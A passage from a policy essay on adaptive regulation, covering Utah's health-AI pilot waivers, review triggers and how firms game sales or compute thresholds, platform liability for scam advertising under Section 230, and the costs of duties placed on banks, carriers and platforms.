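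Regulatory capacity is another limit. The state asked the medical board to help assess about 40 new proposals, and each would need its own terms and audits. Vaidya (2026) reported on October 6 in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that the state had approved three more trials, which could eventually lead to care plans and medications without human review. The first term of Doctronic's one-year waiver ran until that month, but the office can grant two 12-month extensions, so the waiver could last until October 2028.

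Studies of older sandboxes mostly measure whether the firms did well. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened an influential sandbox for financial technology in 2016. Cornelli and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements found that firms raised about 15% more capital in the two years after they entered. The regulator reported that around 90% of the first group to finish testing went on toward a wider launch. Neither figure measures whether customers were safer. Some of the extra capital may have come from investors who mistook admission for official approval. Utah tries to limit that risk by barring Doctronic from advertising its participation without permission.

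### Triggers for a review

Utah's 250-prescription rule loosens supervision once that count is reached, though the office still has to approve the change. Most proposed triggers would tighten supervision instead.

In *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, Reuel and Undheim (2024) propose addressing the pacing problem with an approach borrowed from environmental management. Governments would set binding minimum standards and revise them as evidence came in, involving more people than ordinary rulemaking does. Reuel and Undheim also suggest writing into a law the conditions that would force officials to revisit it.

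Their main example is the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Reuel and Undheim warn that developers will train to just below this threshold or split a model into several products. The Act lets the European Commission amend the threshold, contrary to their claim that it has no provision for updating it, but developers can stay just below a new threshold too.

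Schrepel (2026), in *Adaptive Regulation*, distinguishes "future-proof" rules, which lawmakers word broadly so that they will last, from rules designed to change. The first draft of the AI Act sorted systems by their intended purpose. ChatGPT had no single purpose, so lawmakers had to redesign the Act, and they could do so only because they had not yet adopted it. Schrepel judges adaptive laws by four things:

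- whether officials can observe how the rule is working
- whether set triggers tell them when to reconsider it
- whether there is a clear procedure for changing it
- whether some institution learns from the results

Schrepel applied this test to eight EU digital laws and found plenty of review clauses and similar devices, but concluded that the laws were still written for technology that changes predictably. He also warns that rules that officials can alter at will invite arbitrary enforcement. Publishing a trigger in advance reduces that danger, because firms know what would reopen the rule. Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) had instead proposed giving the Commission wider powers to amend the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. This would be faster but less democratic, although the European Parliament and the member states could still object.

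These are arguments about design, and none of the three shows that an adaptive rule has reduced harm. In the case of compounded weight-loss drugs, the FDA's weakest point on Schrepel's list was observation. Outsourcing facilities report to the agency twice a year on the drugs they have made, but most state-licensed pharmacies do not. A useful trigger would have required monthly figures from every pharmacy on how many patients received each copied drug and which company had referred them, along with comparable reports of injuries.

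If the FDA had received those figures and been required to review any seller whose sales of compounded drugs passed $10 million a month, Medvi would have triggered a review in February or April 2025, based on the two sales estimates given earlier. Its sales for the year then stood at $15 million to $27 million. The FDA's warning letter came 10 to 12 months later, after more than $500 million in sales.

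A trigger based on complaints would probably have fired later, because Medvi's early customers took their complaints to Reddit. It would also have to count complaints per customer, or every large seller would set it off. Drug makers could file complaints against their rivals, and sellers could use refunds to keep customers from complaining. A wide price gap between the copy and the approved drug could also serve as a trigger for the agency to plan a longer wind-down, since it suggests that many customers will resist going back.

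Splitting a business is the obvious way around a sales threshold. At $3 million a day, Medvi was taking in about $90 million a month by the spring of 2026, so dividing its sales among ten companies could have kept each below $10 million a month. If each company cost $20,000 to set up, as Medvi did, all ten would have cost $200,000, or less than two hours of sales. AI tools make this cheaper. The FDA could counter it by adding up sales by pharmacy or prescribing network, so that ten storefronts sharing a supplier would count as one.

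Regulators could also keep the threshold secret to make it harder to game. Three US drug distributors already use hidden limits under a national opioid settlement they reached in 2021. They cap the controlled drugs that each pharmacy can order and are not allowed to reveal the cap. But in 2023 the New York Times reported that pharmacies were hitting these limits and could not fill legitimate prescriptions, including some for anxiety and attention disorders.

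If regulators publish a threshold, people may rush to act before the restriction takes effect. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for the day if prices fell 7%. Investors sold early to avoid being trapped, and regulators dropped the rule within a week. Sellers who expect a restriction on their product might likewise advertise more before it starts. A trigger that only starts a review gives them less reason to rush, and a false alarm then takes up staff time instead of interrupting a patient's treatment. But the review still needs staff, and the FDA took 308 days to write to Empower Pharmacy after inspecting it.

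### Why intermediaries are easier to reach

An operator can replace a website in an afternoon, but finding a new pharmacy, bank or phone carrier takes longer. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko and colleagues bought goods advertised in spam emails and traced the payments. Three banks handled the payments for about 95% of the goods.

The trades described here similarly depend on a few intermediaries, and OpenLoop alone serves more than 170 organizations. These companies also keep records and have licenses or assets to lose, which is why the FCC got a settlement from Lingo Telecom but nothing from Kramer. Intermediaries can also act without a court, as Walmart and CVS did when they cut off Done Global about two years before the arrests.

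Intermediaries are a weak check on operators because they earn money from them. In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. It estimated that its users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day. Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud, and charged higher prices to suspected advertisers below that threshold. In early 2025, the team responsible was not allowed to take measures that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue.

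Meta called the 10% estimate rough and overly inclusive, and said user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. But the documents also show that it expected fines of up to $1 billion. Even if only a quarter of the $16 billion came from real scams, that income would be four times the largest fine it expected. A duty on platforms will change little unless breaking it costs them more than they earn from the scam advertisements.

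### Section 230

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is an obstacle to such a duty. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material that someone else supplied, and it overrides state laws that conflict with it. If an affiliate uploads a video of an invented doctor, the affiliate is liable for it but Meta usually isn't. This is one reason the attorneys general could do no more than write to Meta about AI-generated weight-loss pictures.

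The protection doesn't cover federal crimes. In 2011 Google forfeited $500 million over advertisements from Canadian pharmacies that illegally shipped prescription drugs to Americans. It also doesn't cover a company's own deception. In 2016 a federal appeals court held LeadClick, which managed affiliates for a weight-loss seller, responsible for the affiliates' fake news sites because it knew about them and took part. That precedent matters to anyone who runs an affiliate program like Medvi's. In 2024 another appeals court let users sue Meta for allegedly breaking its own promise to act against scam advertisements.

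Section 230 is also no defense for a pharmacy that ships an unlawful drug or a network whose doctors prescribe it, because both do more than host other people's content. US regulators can therefore impose duties on those businesses without waiting for Congress to change the law on platforms.

### Results and costs of the duties

Since October 2024, UK banks have had to refund most victims who are tricked into sending a transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. The Payment Systems Regulator found that victims got back 88% of the money lost in covered cases during the first nine months. But the trade body UK Finance reported that losses to such scams rose 12% year on year in the first half of 2025, while cases fell 8%. The rule has clearly protected victims so far, but it is uncertain whether it has reduced fraud. Most of these scams begin online, and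 the platforms pay nothing towards the refunds. EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 that a platform should have to compensate banks if it leaves up fraudulent content after somebody reports it.

Taiwan requires platforms to verify who pays for advertisements. Reuters reported that scam advertisements there fell by about 90% afterwards, according to Meta's documents, but that some of the blocked advertising moved to other countries. Verification therefore seems to work, but a country that requires it alone may shift some scam advertising elsewhere.

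Duties on carriers have a weaker record. Large US carriers have had to label calls with a caller ID rating since June 2021. The call-blocking company YouMail estimates that Americans received about 50 billion robocalls that year and 53 billion in 2024. Those totals include lawful calls such as appointment reminders, so scam calls may have fallen even though the total rose. In August 2025 the FCC took the much harsher step of removing more than 1,200 providers from the registry that carriers must check.

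Enforcement against platforms can also be slow. The EU's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to keep searchable archives of their advertisements since August 2023, but the European Commission did not issue its first fine under the Act until December 2025. It fined X €120 million, partly because the company's archive was inadequate. Such archives can help expose deceptive advertising, as when Buntz found Medvi's invented doctors in Meta's archive.

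Wrongful blocking is the most predictable drawback. If 1% of a million advertisements are scams, a filter that catches 95% of the scams but also flags 2% of honest advertisements would block 9,500 scams and 19,800 honest advertisements. About two-thirds of the blocked advertisements would be honest. A platform that faces penalties only for the scams it misses has little reason to reduce these errors.

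An intermediary may also drop a whole category of advertising to be safe. In 2018, after Congress removed Section 230's protection for content that promotes sex trafficking, Craigslist closed its personal ads altogether. A strict duty on weight-loss advertising could similarly silence lawful telehealth clinics and leave the market to Novo and Lilly. A private company would make that decision without a judge. Small firms would feel the burden most. If certification cost $2,000 a year, Medvi could have paid for it with about a minute's sales, but a doctor practicing alone would notice the expense.

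Checking identity is less risky than judging content. A platform that verifies an advertiser's legal name, address and, for prescription drugs, its pharmacy doesn't have to decide whether a medical claim is true. Regulators and courts can decide that, and regulators will know whom to sue. Advertisers would need a quick appeal to a human reviewer when the check goes wrong, and the platform should pay for it so that it has a reason to make fewer mistakes.
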